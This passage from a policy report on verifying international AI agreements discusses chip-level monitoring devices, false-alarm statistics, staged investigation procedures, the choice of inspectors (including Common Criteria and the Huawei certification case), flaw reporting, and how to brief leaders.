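Using two unrelated designs would limit the damage. If each has a 2 per cent chance of containing a usable shutdown backdoor, a state that relies on one design has a 2 per cent chance of losing all its chips. If it splits its chips equally between the two, it has about a 4 per cent chance of losing at least half but only a 0.04 per cent chance of losing everything. That benefit could disappear if both designs depend on the same supplier. Devices that can only report, and cannot stop a chip, would be safer, but the parties would have to give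 up automatic enforcement. They may have to do so anyway, because Ansari expects many states to reject any remote shutdown power that gives one country leverage over the rest. The International Atomic Energy Agency cannot shut down nuclear plants remotely.

### Ten alarms a month

The calculations so far treat a detected violation as a clear event, but inspectors see ambiguous evidence, such as a failed signature or a broken sensor. With 100,000 devices and a false-alarm rate of 0.01 per cent a month, B should expect ten false alarms every month, any of which could look like an attack.

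Some of the ten alarms will have ordinary explanations. Baker and colleagues cite two studies of random memory errors, one reporting up to about one error per billion hours of a device's operation and the other up to about 30. Together, the 100,000 devices run for about 73 million hours a month, so memory errors would account for at most about two of the alarms. Bad solder, heat and software mistakes would have to explain the rest.

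The total also fluctuates. If faults are independent, about one month in five will have 13 alarms or more, so an attacker who caused three extra alarms a month could escape notice for some time. Over a year, however, the attacker would raise the expected total from 120 to 156, which chance alone would reach in only about one year in a thousand. B should therefore keep long records. It should also compare buildings, because one with five times its share of alarms deserves attention even if the national total looks normal.

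Such comparisons require a reliable figure for the normal rate. Cankaya recommends extensive testing before deployment to learn what causes false alarms. A would benefit from an inflated figure, because A could then hide more attacks among the supposed faults. Both sides should therefore run the trials together, preferably on hardware that neither side has had alone.

### From an alarm to a finding

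The parties cannot safely dismiss every alarm as a malfunction or treat every one as a violation. Cankaya proposes that they agree in advance on a series of steps, each disclosing more than the last, that ends with attributing the alarm to either error or malice, but does not specify the details. Baker and colleagues describe several possible responses to ambiguous evidence. The procedure below combines the two proposals.

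| Step | What A provides | Who examines it | What could close the case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clarification | The device's error log and repair history | B's engineers | A known fault that fits the log |
| Consultation | Camera records and meter readings | A standing commission of experts from both states | An explanation that both sides accept |
| Focused inspection | The device, and a larger random sample from the same hall | A laboratory under joint supervision | A fault that engineers can reproduce, or physical signs of tampering |
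| Wider access | More detailed test results, then code and work records | A's own staff at first, then a few named experts from B | Evidence that accounts for the device's work, or fails to |
| Finding | A written reply | The commission | Accident, tampering by A, or tampering by B or a supplier |

In a typical month, clarification might explain eight of the ten alarms, perhaps because both sides' meters recorded a voltage dip when they went off. Consultation might explain another. The laboratory would receive the last device under seal and check its mesh, circuits and permanent memory. If heating set off the alarm again, both in this device and in untouched ones from the same batch, the commission could record a manufacturing fault. A mesh that had been cut and repaired would suggest tampering by A, unless B's technicians had also had access.

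Each step reveals more of A's secrets. Baker and colleagues note that a test that returns a few kilobytes instead of a yes or no would reveal too little to expose a large model, but might still leak an algorithm or some training data. B might therefore be tempted to cause alarms just to gain access, and the finding has to allow for that possibility. The commission should approve each move to wider access, and it should have neutral members so that A can't block every request.

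A could also refuse to cooperate. Baker and colleagues note that nuclear inspectors may presume a violation when a state refuses, and that an agreement can make refusal itself a violation. B then need not prove what A was hiding. This is harsh on a state with an honest reason for secrecy, so the agreement should set out an alternative in advance, such as examination by experts from a neutral country.

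In an emergency, B could ask A to switch off the suspected chips during the investigation. Idling 100,000 H100s for a week would cost about $34 million at the $2 per chip-hour that Baker and colleagues assume. That is affordable if B suspects a dangerous training run, but far too expensive for a routine alarm.

Some cases will remain unsolved, for instance when a device has erased the evidence. Baker and colleagues suggest partial penalties, so that A cannot build up a serious violation from many small ambiguous ones. An honest A would sometimes be penalised too, so the penalties should be mild and easy to reverse. For example, three unexplained alarms in one hall might triple the rate of inspection there for six months.

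Other governments also need to be able to check the finding. An extension of Aumann and Lindell's work in cryptography requires that a victim of cheating be able to prove it to outsiders. Signed logs and sealed samples, with copies held by several parties, would serve that purpose here.

### Who should do the checking

Each state could send the devices to its own *national laboratory*. Neither would have to trust the other's staff, and each could use secret methods of attack without disclosing them. But the two laboratories may reach opposite conclusions, and a third country without a good laboratory of its own would not know which to believe.

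A *joint body* could examine the same sample with both sides present and issue one finding. Harack and colleagues think verifying agreements about AI in data centres could be possible within a few years. One of their schemes includes a data centre that both sides have verified, which a joint body might run. The body would need staff whom neither government could easily pressure. Cankaya suggests inspection teams whose members have diverse backgrounds and watch one another. However, a joint body can deadlock, and each state would withhold its best methods from staff who reported to its rival.

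*Accredited private evaluators* already do similar work under Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating the security of computer products. A licensed laboratory tests a product against a written list of security claims, and a certification body issues a certificate. Under the accompanying recognition arrangement, 18 states, including the United States and India, issue certificates, and another 18, including Britain, only accept them. China and Russia are not members, so the arrangement doesn't cover the rivals most likely to need an AI agreement.

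Even members recognise only some of each other's certificates. The standard has seven assurance levels, from EAL1 to EAL7. *Recognition of CC (Common Criteria) certificates in the context of the CCRA*, from Germany's federal cybersecurity agency, BSI, explains that members recognise certificates up to EAL2, or when the evaluation follows a set of requirements that they developed together. States thus accept foreign certificates most readily when the evaluation is least demanding. Certification is also neither an endorsement nor a warranty, according to the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Common Criteria* page.

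Huawei's experience shows that a security certificate may not persuade governments to trust a supplier. In 2020 the private laboratory DEKRA finished evaluating software for one of the company's 5G base stations at EAL4+, for certification by Spain's Centro Criptológico Nacional, which belongs to the country's intelligence service. The certificate covered the core part of one software version, and Huawei both developed the software and sponsored the evaluation. Germany later ordered operators to remove Huawei's components from the core of their 5G networks by 2026, as WorldECR (2025) reported. The European Commission also repeated its advice to restrict or exclude the company, according to The Stack's *EU warns members over Huawei threat after Spain signs wiretap data deal*. Even so, atsec's *Common Criteria* page lists a 2026 certificate for another Huawei network product under the EU's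 own scheme.

These decisions are consistent. DEKRA assessed whether one version of the software met its stated claims. The governments that excluded Huawei were also judging whether Beijing might pressure the company in future, which no laboratory can test.

Private evaluators would be most useful for routine work, such as repeating published tests on each new batch. The commission should choose and pay them, so that they do not depend on the maker for business. National laboratories should search for backdoors in parallel, because they have the strongest motive to find a rival's. A joint body should handle sampled devices and disputed alarms, because both sides need to see the same evidence in those cases.

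Experts may be hard to find for all three. One academic whom Baker and colleagues interviewed estimated that the United States has 100 to 200 hardware security researchers, including graduate students, and thought that only a handful of American groups were very good at attacking hardware. Another counted at least 200 serious researchers in Europe. An agreement would have to include funding for training. Even then, evaluators with different employers might have learned the same methods from the same teachers.

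### When an inspector finds a flaw

An inspector who finds a flaw may have reason not to report it. B's laboratory could use the flaw to read A's data, and A's could use it to falsify reports. A shared design makes hiding a flaw risky for both, but a laboratory that believed it was well ahead of its rival might take that risk.

The agreement should require each laboratory to report every flaw to all parties by a fixed deadline. The laboratories could exchange hashes of their reports before reading one another's, so that none could copy another's findings or later claim to have reported a flaw it had left out. Hashes would not show whether a laboratory had left out any flaws, so neutral engineers could plant harmless flaws in some of the samples and see how many each laboratory reported. A laboratory that found every planted flaw but repeatedly missed real ones that its rivals considered easy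 to find would come under suspicion.

The overlap between reports also gives a rough idea of how many flaws remain undiscovered. Suppose A's laboratory reports 20 flaws and B's reports 15, with ten flaws appearing in both reports. B's laboratory found half of A's 20, so its 15 are probably about half of all the flaws, which suggests a total of about 30. The two laboratories have found 25 between them, leaving about five. The true number is likely to be higher, because both laboratories tend to find the same easy flaws, and the method is a poor guide to backdoors designed to be hard to find.

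Reporting a flaw to every party is dangerous until the flaw is repaired, because each party then knows how to exploit it. A small joint team could prepare the repair before the others receive the technical details, but its members might pass those details on. The parties should all learn at once that a serious flaw exists, and should rely more on seals, meters and extra inspections until enough signatories have approved the repair.

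### Advising leaders who cannot check the evidence

A president or party secretary cannot judge a microscope image or a proof, and has to rely on advisers who may be too confident. Cankaya cites the mistaken certainty about Iraq's weapons of mass destruction as a warning against escalating on ambiguous technical evidence. Advisers should therefore separate what inspectors observed from what they infer. A report would be more useful if, instead of only concluding that "the chips are clean", it stated that inspectors opened 299 randomly chosen chips and found no alterations, that they would probably have found one if at least 1 per cent of the chips had been altered, and that they could not have recognised certain changes to the dopants.

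Britain's Huawei Oversight Board set a useful precedent by reporting "only limited assurance" when it could not honestly say more. Advisers can add a probability if they name the assumption it depends on most. A second team with access to the same evidence should argue the opposite case. If the experts disagree, the leader should hear both views and learn which test could decide between them.

A and B could also publish a joint account of the facts and each draw their own conclusions from it. Before the devices go into service, each government should decide which findings would lead it to ask for more inspections, suspend its obligations or leave the agreement. Officials will find it easier to agree on these responses before they know which country or company a finding will embarrass.

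Even when inspectors report the technical finding that A has complied, leaders still need to know whether the rule is worth verifying. Baker and colleagues caution that inspectors may prove that a training run stayed below a limit without showing that the resulting model is safe.

If B's intelligence agencies alone would have a 30 per cent chance of detecting a violation, extra checks that raise it to 79 per cent are a great improvement. About one violation in five would still escape, which may trouble a leader who wants certainty. Whether the checks justify the agreement depends on what B gives up in return. If B only has to report its own large training runs, it loses little when A cheats unnoticed. But if B has stopped developing more powerful models because it believes A has done the same, one missed violation could leave it far behind.
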